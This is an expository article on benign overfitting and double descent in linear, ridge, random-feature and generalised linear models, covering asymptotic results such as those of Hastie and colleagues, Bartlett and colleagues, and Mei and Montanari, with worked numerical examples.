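# Benign overfitting and overparameterisation in random-feature and generalised linear models: what the asymptotic results establish

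## The puzzle, the models and four different claims

A statistical model overfits when it follows its training data, including the random errors, so closely that it predicts new data badly. Overfitting is benign when the model fits even those errors exactly and still predicts well. The topic became prominent in statistics and machine learning theory in the late 2010s because neural networks, which often have more adjustable parameters than training samples, seemed to do something like this routinely. Neural networks are hard to analyse, but some simpler models behave similarly. For linear regression, random-feature models and generalised linear models, mathematicians have computed the prediction error exactly in the limit of very large problems.

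The classical picture starts from n training samples, each consisting of an input x (a list of d numbers) and a label y. The statistician picks a family of functions and takes the member with the smallest error on the training samples. The goal is a low test error, which is the expected error on a fresh sample. A family with too few parameters misses real structure and one with too many fits noise, so the test error plotted against the number of parameters is U-shaped. On this view, the best number of parameters is at the bottom of the U, and a model with zero training error has far too many.

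In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2019), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues extended the plot further to the right. They took 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image and ten classes. From each image they computed N random Fourier features, which are cosines and sines of the pixel values with randomly drawn frequencies, and they fitted the labels by least squares on those features. When many sets of coefficients fitted equally well, they chose the one with the smallest norm.

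For small N, the test error followed the familiar U-shaped curve. At N = 10,000, or one feature per sample, the training error reached zero and the classifier had no predictive ability. Past this interpolation threshold, the test error fell again and ended up below the bottom of the U, a pattern called double descent. A kernel machine, which is equivalent to using infinitely many features, had a lower test error than the classifier at every finite N. Belkin and colleagues found the same pattern on image, speech and text data, with random forests, and with a two-layer network in which they trained all the weights. They trained that network on 4,000 digits with ten outputs per digit, and its test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or some 50 hidden units.

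Belkin and colleagues base their explanation on the norm of the fit. Every model past the threshold has zero training error, so they cannot be compared by training error. But a wider model has more exact fits to choose from, and as width grows, the fit with the smallest norm becomes smoother and its norm falls. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, the norm (suitably scaled) was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000. Their supporting bound covers only noiseless labels, so it leaves open the harder case of noisy labels.

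*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the double descent curve back to experiments by Vallet and colleagues in 1989, a first theoretical result by Opper and colleagues in 1990, and real-data curves by Duin in 2000.

Label noise is the harder half of the puzzle. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which standard networks fitted an image training set perfectly and still predicted reasonably well, even though the experimenters had corrupted a good share of the labels. The networks had fitted the wrong labels too, but this harmed their predictions less than one would expect.

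### The models

Start with a linear predictor θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a vector of features computed from the input and θ is the vector of coefficients to fit. Ridge regression chooses the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·φ(xᵢ))² + λ‖θ‖²

The ridge penalty λ controls how strongly large coefficients are penalised. Papers scale λ differently, so its values cannot be compared directly across papers. Letting λ go to zero gives the ridgeless solution, which is ordinary least squares when there are fewer features than samples. When there are more features than samples, it is the minimum-norm solution, the smallest θ that fits every label exactly. If X is the matrix with one row of features per sample and y is the vector of labels, the minimum-norm solution is θ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Gradient descent on the squared error converges to the same vector if it starts from zero, which is the main reason people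 think this solution is relevant to neural networks.

A small example shows what the rule does. Take three samples with feature vectors (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and labels 3, 4 and 5. There are four coefficients and three equations, and for any number t the vector

(3 − t, 4 − t, 5 − t, t)

fits all three labels exactly. These fits disagree wildly elsewhere: at a new input (1, 1, 1, 0) the prediction is 12 for t = 0 and −18 for t = 10. The squared norm is 50 − 24t + 4t², which is smallest at t = 3, so the minimum-norm rule picks (0, 1, 2, 3) and predicts 3 at the new input. Ridge regression with λ = 1/3 gives (0.3, 0.8, 1.3, 2.4) instead. It misses the labels somewhat (2.7, 3.2 and 3.7), and as λ shrinks it slides towards (0, 1, 2, 3).

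If a measurement error raises the third label by ε, the minimum-norm coefficients change by ε times (−¼, −¼, ¾, ¼). The prediction at the third training input changes by the full ε because the fit is exact, but the prediction at (1, 1, 1, 0) changes by only ε/4. Fitting noise exactly at a training input can therefore have a smaller effect on predictions elsewhere, and benign overfitting depends on keeping that effect small.

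We can quantify this using bias and variance, which we measure by keeping the training inputs fixed, redrawing the label noise many times and refitting each time. The variance is the mean squared fluctuation of the predictions around their average, and the squared bias is the mean squared gap between that average and the truth. Their sum is the excess error. The test error on noisy labels also includes the noise variance, which no predictor can remove. An interpolating model can have a large bias. If the true coefficients in the example were (3, 4, 5, 0), the minimum-norm rule would always return (0, 1, 2, 3) from noiseless labels.

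A random-feature model is a two-layer neural network with a frozen first layer:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x), with j running from 1 to N

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear activation function, such as the ReLU max(0, u). Training a real network adjusts both the weight vectors wⱼ and the output coefficients aⱼ. In the random-feature model, the wⱼ are drawn at random and then held fixed, and only the N coefficients aⱼ are fitted, so training is ridge regression on the features σ(wⱼ·x). The model therefore cannot learn useful features as a network can. However, as Mei and Montanari (2019) point out in *The generalization error of random features regression*, the number of parameters N can differ from the input dimension d, whereas the two must be equal in plain linear regression. One can therefore change the size of the model without changing the problem.

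As N grows, the model has a definite limit. The predictions of ridge regression depend on the features only through inner products between pairs of inputs, and by the law of large numbers the average

(1/N) Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·x) σ(wⱼ·x′)

settles down to its expected value K(x, x′), a function called the kernel. An infinitely wide random-feature model is therefore kernel ridge regression with kernel K. Random Fourier features with standard normal frequencies lead to the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2). The infinite-width limit can still interpolate: with λ = 0 it returns the exact fit of smallest norm in the space of functions that belongs to the kernel.

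Generalised linear models keep the linear score s = θ·φ(x) but change the loss. For a label y of +1 or −1, logistic regression uses log(1 + e^(−ys)) and the support vector machine uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − ys). Both predict the class from the sign of s. The training data are fitted exactly, or separated, when some θ gives every sample a score with the same sign as its label. The interpolation threshold is the model size at which this first becomes possible, and it need not lie at N = n.

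### What an asymptotic result says

Most of the exact results hold in the proportional limit, in which n, d and N go to infinity together while their ratios stay fixed. Mei and Montanari, for instance, let N/d and n/d tend to constants. The test error, which depends on the random sample when the data set is finite, then converges to a fixed number given by a formula in the two limiting ratios, the noise level, λ and a few constants determined by the activation.

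Loog and colleagues justify the use of ratios with the intuition that sample size matters only relative to the complexity of the model, and physicists were already plotting error against n/N in the 1990s. The clearest example is the peak in error when the number of features N equals the number of samples n. Fitting a linear model means inverting a matrix built from the training inputs. If N grows as fast as n, that matrix does not converge to its expected value, and some of its eigenvalues stay too small. At N = n the smallest are close to zero, so the inverse and the error become very large. Increasing both N and n from a hundred to ten thousand only makes this behaviour more predictable.

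In other limits, the phenomenon disappears or changes. If n grows while N and d stay fixed, as in classical statistics, the matrix does converge and the model never gets near the threshold. If only N grows, the model becomes a kernel machine, and there is no curve in N left to study. A third option is to fix d and let n grow while the model keeps interpolating. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that this is the realistic case, since the input dimension of a given task is fixed. The same method can look harmless in one limit and harmful in another, so a result is hard to interpret unless its limit is stated.

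An exact limit also differs from a bound. The older bounds of learning theory hold for every distribution of the data, so they describe the worst case. The review *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning* notes that they do not contradict double descent, because the error can rise or fall while staying below the bound. Bartlett and colleagues prove much sharper upper and lower bounds on the excess error, which hold for finite n and a wide range of covariances and match up to an unspecified constant. These bounds can establish whether the error goes to zero, but not whether a model with N = 3n beats one with N = 2n, because the constant may be larger than the difference. An exact limit can settle that comparison, but it requires assuming a particular distribution for the data and does not by itself show how large n must be before the formula is accurate.

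### Four claims

People who say that overparameterisation is harmless may mean any of four things.

- *A second descent.* With the data and λ held fixed, the test error falls again as N grows past the interpolation threshold.
- *Large width is best.* The lowest test error over all N comes in the limit of very large N.
- *Zero ridge is best.* For a given model size, no positive λ gives a lower test error than the limit λ → 0.
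- *Benign overfitting in the strict sense.* The labels are noisy, the model fits them exactly, and its excess error over the best possible predictor still tends to zero as n grows.

The MNIST experiment bears on the first two claims. It shows a second descent, and the kernel machine outperformed the model at every finite width tested. No point on the curve used a ridge penalty, so the experiment cannot show that a penalty of zero is best. It also used a single sample size and digits with few wrong labels, so it does not test benign overfitting in the strict sense.

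Mallinar and colleagues sort learning methods by the limit of their expected test error as n grows, and name the alternatives to the strict sense. Here R* is the test error of the best possible predictor, including irreducible label noise, and K is the number of classes.

| | Limit of the test error, regression | Limit of the error rate, classification |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | R* | R* |
| Tempered | above R* but finite | above R* but below 1 − 1/K |
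| Catastrophic | infinite | 1 − 1/K, the rate of random guessing |

Their scheme also covers methods that do not interpolate, so benign overfitting requires an exact fit to the training data in addition to the condition in the top row. The nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts for each new input the label of the closest training input, is a simple tempered case. If the target is smooth and the noise has variance τ², the test error tends to 2τ², because the copied label and the test label contain independent noise. The best predictor has error τ².

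The test error can fall a second time and still be high, because it may be falling from an infinite peak. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) give an example from linear regression with independent features of equal variance and a signal no stronger than the noise. As the ratio of parameters to samples grows from the interpolation threshold to infinity, the error falls towards that of always predicting zero, so every interpolating model on the curve does worse than that trivial predictor. The peak also depends on the regularisation strength λ. In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) attribute double descent to too little regularisation, since the peak in the example they work through disappears when λ takes its best value at each model size.

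The claims about width and ridge are also comparisons, of one N with other Ns and of one λ with other λs. The best N or λ may still give a risk far from R*. In the proportional limit this is often unavoidable. Suppose the target is linear with d unknown coefficients, nothing is known about them in advance, the input directions all have equal variance, and there are three noisy samples per coefficient. That is too little data to estimate the coefficients exactly, however large d is, so every method keeps a positive excess error, whether or not it interpolates. In this setting, an infinitely wide model with λ = 0 could be the best of its family and still be tempered.

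Zero ridge can also be optimal because overparameterised models shrink their coefficients even at λ = 0, an effect that Misiakiewicz and Montanari call self-induced regularisation. If this shrinkage is already at least as strong as the noise level requires, any added penalty increases the error. With clean labels, zero ridge can be optimal even though there is no noise to fit, so its optimality does not show that fitting noise is harmless. Benign overfitting does not imply that zero ridge is optimal either, because a tuned positive λ can do better at every finite n while both excess errors go to zero.

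## Minimum-norm linear regression

Take plain linear regression, with d parameters for d input coordinates. The labels are y = θ*·x plus noise of variance τ², and r² = ‖θ*‖² measures the strength of the signal. In the simplest case the inputs are isotropic: their d coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Hastie and colleagues let n and d grow with d/n tending to γ. The excess error of the minimum-norm solution, which leaves out the irreducible label noise, then converges to

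τ² γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + τ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1.

The inputs need not be Gaussian, as long as their coordinates have a finite moment of order slightly above four.

Both terms of the second line have a short geometric explanation. Suppose first that there is no noise. The labels then depend only on the inner products of θ* with the n training inputs, so any part of θ* perpendicular to all of those inputs does not affect the labels, and the minimum-norm rule sets it to zero. The fit is therefore the projection of θ* onto the span of the training inputs, an n-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. For isotropic Gaussian inputs this subspace is uniformly random, so on average the projection keeps a share n/d of the squared length of θ* and loses 1 − n/d. Every direction has variance one, so the lost squared length equals the squared prediction error, r²(1 − 1/γ).

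A vector ε of label errors changes the coefficients by Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε. The expected squared length of this change is τ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, or equivalently τ²/n times the trace of the pseudoinverse of the sample covariance XᵀX/n. The i-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is one over the squared distance from training input i to the span of the other n − 1. That span leaves d − n + 1 dimensions free, and each adds about one to the squared distance, so the trace is about n/(d − n + 1), which tends to 1/(γ − 1). Near the threshold, each input lies almost inside the span of the others, so fitting its label error separately takes very large coefficients. Below the threshold, the data determine all of θ* and the bias is zero. The same argument applied to the columns of X then shows that the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹ tends to γ/(1 − γ).

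Take a signal of r² = 5 and noise of τ² = 1. Always predicting zero has an excess error of 5.

| d/n | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error, λ = 0 | Excess error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 2.24 |
| 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.24 | 3.47 | 2.94 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.50 | 3.83 | 3.69 |
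| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

The curve has a clear second descent. The interpolating model starts to beat the zero predictor at d/n = 1.25 and reaches its lowest error, 2√5 − 1 ≈ 3.47 (4.47 with label noise included), at d/n = √5/(√5 − 1) ≈ 1.81. But ordinary least squares with d/n below about 0.78 does better than any of the interpolating models, and the overall minimum is at the far left of the curve, where there are many samples per coefficient. Readers should be careful about using the curve to choose a model size, because each point is a different problem, with the same total signal spread over a different number of coefficients.

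The example also shows that the norm of the fit only partly explains double descent. Above the threshold, the squared norm tends to r²/γ + τ²/(γ − 1), so it falls from about 14.5 at d/n = 1.1 to 4.0 at 1.81 and 0.6 at 10. Between 1.81 and 10, the error rises while the norm keeps falling, because the minimum-norm rule is now shrinking the signal along with the noise.

In this model too, the best ridge penalty is positive. It is λ = τ²γ/r², and with it the error increases with d/n without peaking. Hastie and colleagues prove that leave-one-out cross-validation, which chooses λ by predicting each training sample from the others, reaches the same limiting error, so you can reach the errors in the last column of the table without knowing r² or τ².

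### Inputs that move the minimum past the threshold

The isotropic model is unfavourable to large d because an extra input brings no new information about the label. If the label instead depends on very many inputs and the statistician observes only d of them, the unobserved part of the signal behaves like extra label noise, and each new input turns some of that noise into signal the model can fit. Hastie and colleagues analyse the case where the unobserved share of the signal is (1 + γ)^(−a). If r² exceeds τ² and a is at most 1 + τ²/r², the error is lowest at a value of γ above the threshold.

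With r² = 5, τ² = 1 and a = 1, no model below the threshold beats the zero predictor, whose error is 5. The minimum error is only slightly lower, about 4.62 at d/n ≈ 5.3. With the best ridge penalty at each size, the minimum falls to about 4.16, at d/n near 1.4. So the best interpolating model is heavily overparameterised, but a smaller model with a ridge penalty does better.

Correlated inputs can change these results more. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated, and its eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … are the variances along them. If θ* is spread evenly over these directions, the error curve is similar to the isotropic one and a positive λ is always best. The larger changes can occur when θ* is concentrated on the highest-variance directions.

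Hidden factors produce such a θ*. In the latent-factor model of Hastie and colleagues, the label depends linearly on a modest number of factors that nobody observes, and each input is a noisy measurement of a combination of them. As the number of inputs grows, the measurement errors average out, and regression on the inputs approaches regression on the factors themselves. For natural choices of the parameters, the error falls all the way from the threshold to d/n = ∞, where it reaches its overall minimum. (Random features have a similar structure, with the nonlinear part of the activation in the role of the measurement error.)

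At large d/n the best ridge penalty in this model is zero, even though the labels are noisy. When there are many inputs, the measurement errors of different samples are nearly perpendicular, so they add roughly a multiple of the identity matrix to XXᵀ. A ridge penalty also adds a multiple of the identity, so the measurement errors already regularise the fit, an effect called self-induced regularisation. The overfitting is still not benign in the strict sense, because a positive excess error remains when the number of noisy samples per factor is fixed.

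### Effective ranks

What would it take for the excess error to vanish? With isotropic inputs the two terms of the formula pull in opposite directions. The variance 1/(γ − 1) goes to zero only if d grows faster than n, and then the bias tends to the whole signal. The way out is to have the signal in a few strong directions and let a great many weak ones take up the noise. Bartlett and colleagues made this precise with two measures of how many directions remain after the k strongest:

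r_k = (Σ_{i>k} μᵢ) / μ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} μᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} μᵢ²

If the remaining m eigenvalues are all equal, both effective ranks are m. If they are unequal, both are smaller than m, and r_k never exceeds R_k. The split index k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant. It separates the strong directions from a tail whose effective rank r_k is much larger than the sample size n.

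The theorem then has two cases. If k* is at least a certain fraction of n, or if no such k exists, the expected excess error is at least a constant times τ². Otherwise the part of the excess error due to label noise is, up to constants,

τ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The part due to the signal is at most of order r²μ₁√(r₀/n) when r₀ < n, apart from a term that depends on the confidence level. Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariances benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero. They assume the inputs are a linear transformation of independent coordinates with sub-Gaussian tails (no heavier than a Gaussian's).

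The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n samples. The term n/R comes from the tail, the weak directions with total variance T = Σ_{i>k} μᵢ. The weak part of each training input has squared length close to T, and the weak parts of two different inputs are almost perpendicular. To fit the error εᵢ in label i, the minimum-norm rule therefore adds εᵢ/T times the weak part of xᵢ to the coefficients. This changes the prediction at xᵢ by εᵢ, as an exact fit requires. At a new input it changes the prediction by εᵢ/T times the inner product of two unrelated weak parts, which has variance Σ_{i>k} μᵢ². The expected squared effect is therefore τ² Σ_{i>k} μᵢ²/T² = τ²/R_k per sample, and n samples add up to τ²n/R_k.

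Besides being individually weak, the directions must therefore far outnumber the samples and have variances similar enough for R to be large.

### A spectrum that passes and one that fails

In one example, the inputs have 10 directions of variance 1 and n^(5/3) directions of variance 1/n. For n = 1,000, there are 100,000 weak directions of variance 0.001, with a total variance of 100. Removing fewer than 10 of the strong directions leaves an effective rank r_k of at most 110, far below n, while removing all 10 raises it to 100,000. So k* = 10, and both k*/n and n/R are 0.01. As n grows, k*/n, n/R and r₀/n all go to zero, so the sequence is benign.

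These estimates hold only up to constants, but a sharper formula is available. Montanari (2025), in *Overparametrized models*, a set of lecture slides, presents a result obtained with Chen Cheng that covers both the proportional limit and benign overfitting. Let κ be the solution of Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ) = n, let D = Σᵢ μᵢ²/(μᵢ + κ)², and let θᵢ be the component of θ* along direction i. Under conditions on the spectrum, the excess error of the minimum-norm solution is close to

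[κ² Σᵢ μᵢθᵢ²/(μᵢ + κ)² + τ²D/n] / (1 − D/n).

Here κ is the effective ridge penalty, which is positive even though λ = 0. For isotropic inputs, κ = γ − 1, which gives the formula of Hastie and colleagues. For the spectrum with 10 strong directions and n = 1,000, κ is about 0.1. If the signal lies entirely in the strong directions, the excess error is about 0.018τ² + 0.008r². The noise term is close to the earlier rough estimate of 0.02τ².

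Overfitting is not benign when each direction has half the variance of the one before, μᵢ = 2^(−i). The variance remaining after the first k directions is 2^(−k), which is twice the next eigenvalue. So r_k = 2 for every k, meaning that only about two of the infinitely many weak directions matter at any scale. Because r_k never reaches bn, the excess error stays above a constant times τ² however large n becomes.

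Slower decay helps little if the covariance stays fixed as n grows. Bartlett and colleagues show that, among spectra of the form k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 are benign, which excludes ordinary power laws. Adding a little isotropic noise to inputs with finitely many dimensions is a more robust route. It makes an exponentially decaying spectrum benign, provided that the number of dimensions grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small. With n² dimensions and a total added variance of 1, the excess error is at most of order (ln n)/n. Bartlett and colleagues consider this high-dimensional but finite setting the typical one for benign overfitting.

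A condition on so many tiny eigenvalues is fragile. In *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, Laitinen Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026) construct two sequences of covariance matrices whose difference becomes negligible relative to their size. The formula with κ gives a variance that vanishes for one sequence and tends to about 0.17τ² for the other. A covariance estimate that is accurate in the usual matrix norms can therefore be insufficient to determine whether overfitting is benign. Strong directions matter much less, since adding k of them changes D/n by at most 3k/n, however large their variances.

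### Adding a ridge penalty

Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, extended the theorem to positive and negative λ and gave a much sharper account of the bias. With the squared error averaged over the samples, their bounds for a suitable split k are, up to constants,

squared bias: Σ_{i>k} μᵢθᵢ² + (λ + T/n)² Σ_{i≤k} θᵢ²/μᵢ

variance: τ² (k/n + n Σ_{i>k} μᵢ² / (nλ + T)²)

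The penalty enters only through the sum λ + T/n, so the weak directions act on the strong ones like a ridge penalty of size T/n. In the example with 10 strong directions, this implicit penalty is 100/1,000 = 0.1 and the bias estimate is 0.01r², compared with 0.33r² from the earlier bound of order √(r₀/n). The first bias term reflects the complete loss of any signal in the weak directions, so benign overfitting depends on which directions contain the signal as well as on the spectrum.

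Tsigler and Bartlett also dropped the assumption of independent coordinates from their main upper bound, so the bound applies to many kernel methods. They still needed the assumption for the matching lower bound on the variance, and their lower bound on the bias holds on average over random signs of the true coefficients.

For the spectrum that halves at every step, the excess error goes to zero if k grows like √n and λ shrinks accordingly, whereas at λ = 0 it does not. With n = 1,000, k = 32 and λ = 2^(−33), or about 10^(−10), the variance bound is roughly 0.03τ² and the bias is negligible for a θ* of moderate length. The effect of a penalty depends on its size relative to the eigenvalues it is added to, and only about 33 directions here have a variance of at least 10^(−10). The penalised model therefore leaves most of the label noise unfitted and is not close to interpolating.

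If there are enough weak directions, the implicit penalty T/n can be larger than needed for the noise level, and the strong coefficients shrink too much. A negative λ cancels part of this penalty. For k strong directions and a flat tail, Tsigler and Bartlett find that a negative λ can perform better than λ = 0 when the number of weak directions is much larger than n²/k and the noise is low. The best penalty can therefore be positive, zero or negative, depending on the spectrum and the signal.

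### Other norms and other input distributions

All of this concerns the Euclidean norm, which is the relevant one for gradient descent started from zero. Other training algorithms lead to other norms. In various regimes, for example, the optimiser Adam selects the exact fit that minimises the largest absolute coefficient. Both norms belong to the ℓp family, (Σ|θᵢ|^p)^(1/p), with the Euclidean norm at p = 2 and the largest absolute coefficient as the limit p = ∞. Minimising the norm at p = 1 favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients. Except at p = 2, the fit usually has no closed formula, and until 2026 the proofs of benign overfitting for these other norms relied on Gaussian inputs.

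*Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Bizeul, 2026) removed that restriction for p between 1 and 2, excluding values very close to 1, when the inputs are isotropic and sub-Gaussian and the signal has few nonzero coefficients. This setting has no weak directions, and the Euclidean rule fails there because of its bias, as in the isotropic formula. But minimising a norm that favours sparse solutions can recover the signal and still spread the noise widely.

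Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, returned to the split between strong and weak directions and treated every p > 1, including p = ∞, for independent sub-Gaussian coordinates. Suppose there are k strong coordinates, which carry the whole signal, and m weak ones of variance s², and define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, overfitting is benign if k is much smaller than n and

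s² m^(2/q) k^(max(2/p − 1, 0)) ≪ n ≪ m^(min(2/q, 1)).

For p = 2 this reduces to s²m ≪ n ≪ m, meaning that the total weak variance is small compared with n and the number of weak directions is large compared with n. This agrees with the condition of Bartlett and colleagues, and the example with 10 strong directions satisfies it, since 100 ≪ 1,000 ≪ 100,000. The same example does not satisfy the condition at p = 1.5, where the right-hand side drops from 100,000 to about 2,150, only about twice n, or at p = ∞, where the left-hand side rises from 100 to ten million. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so overfitting could still be harmless in these two cases, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

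Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, also go beyond sub-Gaussian inputs. They prove upper bounds for every finite q > 1 under weaker assumptions, one of which requires only mild conditions on the moments of the inputs. For the Euclidean norm, they quote the current necessary and sufficient condition for benign overfitting. It requires few strong directions compared with n, a tail with large effective rank, a total tail variance that is small compared with n in relation to the strong part of the signal, and vanishing signal in the tail.

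For p = 1, the minimum-ℓ1 fit is benign with Gaussian inputs of suitable covariance if the dimension is large enough. Barzilai and Shamir replace the Gaussian coordinates with coin flips of the same variances, in a dimension exponential in n. For a suitable noise distribution, the excess error is then at least τ²(log n)/9 with probability at least 1/5, so it grows with n. The two cases differ in the ℓ1 norm needed to fit the residuals left by the strong coordinates. For Gaussian inputs, this norm depends on the root-mean-square residual, so the coefficients of the strong coordinates end up close to their least-squares values. Coin-flip inputs in such a high dimension almost surely contain every possible pattern of signs across the n samples. The norm then depends on the largest single residual, and a few extreme label errors determine the fit. Whether the minimum-ℓ1 fit is benign can therefore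 differ between two input distributions with the same covariance, although for every p > 1 the theorem of Barzilai and Shamir covers both.

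## Random features on the sphere: the Mei and Montanari theorem

The width N of a random-feature model can grow without changing the learning problem, unlike the number of parameters in plain linear regression. Mei and Montanari found the exact limiting error of such a model for every width, sample size and positive ridge penalty. In most of the cases they plot, very wide models have the lowest error, even though all inputs are observed.

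### The set-up and the theorem

Each input x is a random point on the sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. Its coordinates have mean zero and variance one, and two independent inputs are almost perpendicular. The weight vectors wⱼ are random points on the same sphere, and feature j is σ(wⱼ·x/√d). Dividing by √d makes the argument of σ behave like a standard normal variable G. The N output coefficients aⱼ minimise

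(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (N/d) λ‖a‖².

The activation function enters the result only through averages over G:

μ₀ = E σ(G), μ₁ = E Gσ(G), μ\*² = E σ(G)² − μ₀² − μ₁².

These constants split σ(G) into a constant μ₀, a linear part μ₁G, and a nonlinear remainder of variance μ\*² uncorrelated with both. The ratio ζ = μ₁/μ\* measures how close the activation is to linear. For the ReLU, μ₁ is 0.5 and μ\*² is 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091, so ζ² ≈ 2.75. The theorem assumes that all three constants are nonzero and that σ and its derivative grow at most exponentially.

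The labels are y = β₀ + β·x + h(x) + ε. The linear part has variance r² = ‖β‖² and the label noise ε has variance τ². The nonlinear part h is a Gaussian process with variance η² and a covariance that depends only on the angle between two inputs. One example is a quadratic form with random coefficients. The signal-to-noise ratio is ρ = r²/(τ² + η²), so the nonlinear part counts as noise.

Now fix λ > 0 and let N, n and d go to infinity with N/d → p and n/d → q. The excess error then converges to

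r²B + (τ² + η²)V + η².

B is the squared bias per unit of linear signal and V is the variance per unit of noise. Both depend only on ζ, p, q and λ/μ\*². The model never learns h, which leaves an error of η², and h also disturbs the fit of the linear part exactly as label noise of the same variance would. This is plausible from a count of coefficients: a quadratic function of d inputs has about d²/2 of them, and the number of samples is only a multiple of d. (Learning such functions takes widths and sample sizes that grow like higher powers of d.)

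Mei and Montanari write B and V as ratios of polynomials of degree five. The polynomials simplify, and an equivalent statement is shorter. Let c be the positive solution of

(p − s)(q − s) = pqcλ/μ₁², with b = c/(1 + c), s = b + c/ζ² and s < min(p, q).

Then, with Δ = (p − b²)(q − b²) − (s − b²)²,

B = q(1 − b)[p(1 − b) + b(s − b)]/Δ,

V = q(p − b²)/Δ − 1.

The number b is the share of the linear part that the fitted function retains on average.

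### How the proof works

Ridge regression has an explicit solution, so the test error is an explicit function of random matrices: the matrix Z of features at the training inputs, the matrix H of inner products between inputs, and the matrix Q of inner products between weight vectors. Mei and Montanari first show that they can replace the covariance matrix of the features, apart from its constant part, by μ₁²Q + μ\*²·I. The error then reduces to three traces involving Q, H and the inverse of ZᵀZ + λpq·I.

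These traces depend on the eigenvectors of ZᵀZ as well as its eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues alone are not enough to compute them. Mei and Montanari therefore place Z, Q and H as blocks in a single symmetric matrix with N + n rows, with an adjustable coefficient on each block. The required traces are all derivatives of one function, the logarithm of this matrix's determinant, with respect to those coefficients.

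Mei and Montanari find that function by removing a single neuron or a single sample from the large matrix. A standard identity expresses the corresponding diagonal entry of the inverse in terms of the remaining matrix. In high dimensions the random fluctuations average out, and the entry depends only on the average diagonal entries of the inverse. This gives two equations, one for neurons and one for samples. The difficulty is that the removed neuron and the remaining matrix share the same inputs. Mei and Montanari therefore split every vector into a component along the removed neuron's weight vector and a perpendicular component. The first changes the matrix only by a low-rank term, which they treat explicitly, and the second is independent of the removed neuron.

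The same limiting error holds for a simpler model with Gaussian features

μ₀ + μ₁wⱼ·x/√d + μ\*gⱼ,

where the gⱼ are independent standard normal variables. The nonlinear remainders of different features are nearly uncorrelated, so together they behave like independent measurement errors. This is the latent-factor structure from linear regression, with the d inputs as the factors and each feature as a noisy measurement of a combination of them. (Later work extended this Gaussian equivalence to other losses.)

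### Simulations

Mei and Montanari compared the formula with ReLU models fitted to the noiseless linear target of variance 1, with three samples per input dimension. They averaged 20 runs at each width, for several values of d, at both λ = 10⁻⁸ and λ = 10⁻³. The simulated errors agreed closely with the formula. At λ = 10⁻⁸ the error peaked sharply at N = n, although the labels had no noise. At λ = 10⁻³ the formula gives an error of about 0.58 at N = n, so even a small penalty removes most of the peak.

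A second experiment, with d = 100 and n = 300, tested whether nonlinear structure really acts like noise. It used the following targets:

- x₁ with label noise of variance 0.5,
- x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 without label noise,
- x₁ + x₁x₂/√2 without label noise.

The nonlinear terms also have variance 0.5, so the formula predicts the same test error for all three targets once label noise is included. The simulated errors were very close to each other. The theorem covers random nonlinear parts, but these two are fixed functions, so the simulations give evidence for a case the theorem does not cover. Mei and Montanari expect the formula to hold for fixed functions in general but do not prove it.

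### The ridgeless limit

As λ goes to zero, s tends to the smaller of N/d and n/d, and the formulas become simple. For a linear target, the excess error below the threshold (N < n) is

r²(1 − b) n/(n − N) + τ² N/(n − N).

Above the threshold (N > n) it is

E∞ + [r²(1 − b) + τ²] n/(N − n), where E∞ = [r²q(1 − b)² + τ²b²]/(q − b²).

In both cases, c solves c/(1 + c) + c/ζ² = min(N, n)/d, so b no longer changes with N once N exceeds n, and E∞ is the error of an infinitely wide model.

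The first line explains why there is a peak even without label noise. The quantity r²(1 − b) is the part of the linear target that N random features cannot express, even with unlimited data. With N = d ReLU features, it is 45% of the signal. This part acts as noise in the least-squares fit, which amplifies it near the threshold just as it amplifies label noise. In isotropic linear regression, the model can express the whole target, so the bias has no peak.

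The numerical example below uses the ReLU with n/d = 3, r² = 1 and τ² = 0.5. Its entries exclude irreducible label noise, which would add 0.5 to each total.

| N/d | Squared bias | Variance from label noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.746 | 0.152 | 0.898 |
| 1 | 0.672 | 0.250 | 0.922 |
| 3 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 6 | 0.173 | 0.661 | 0.834 |
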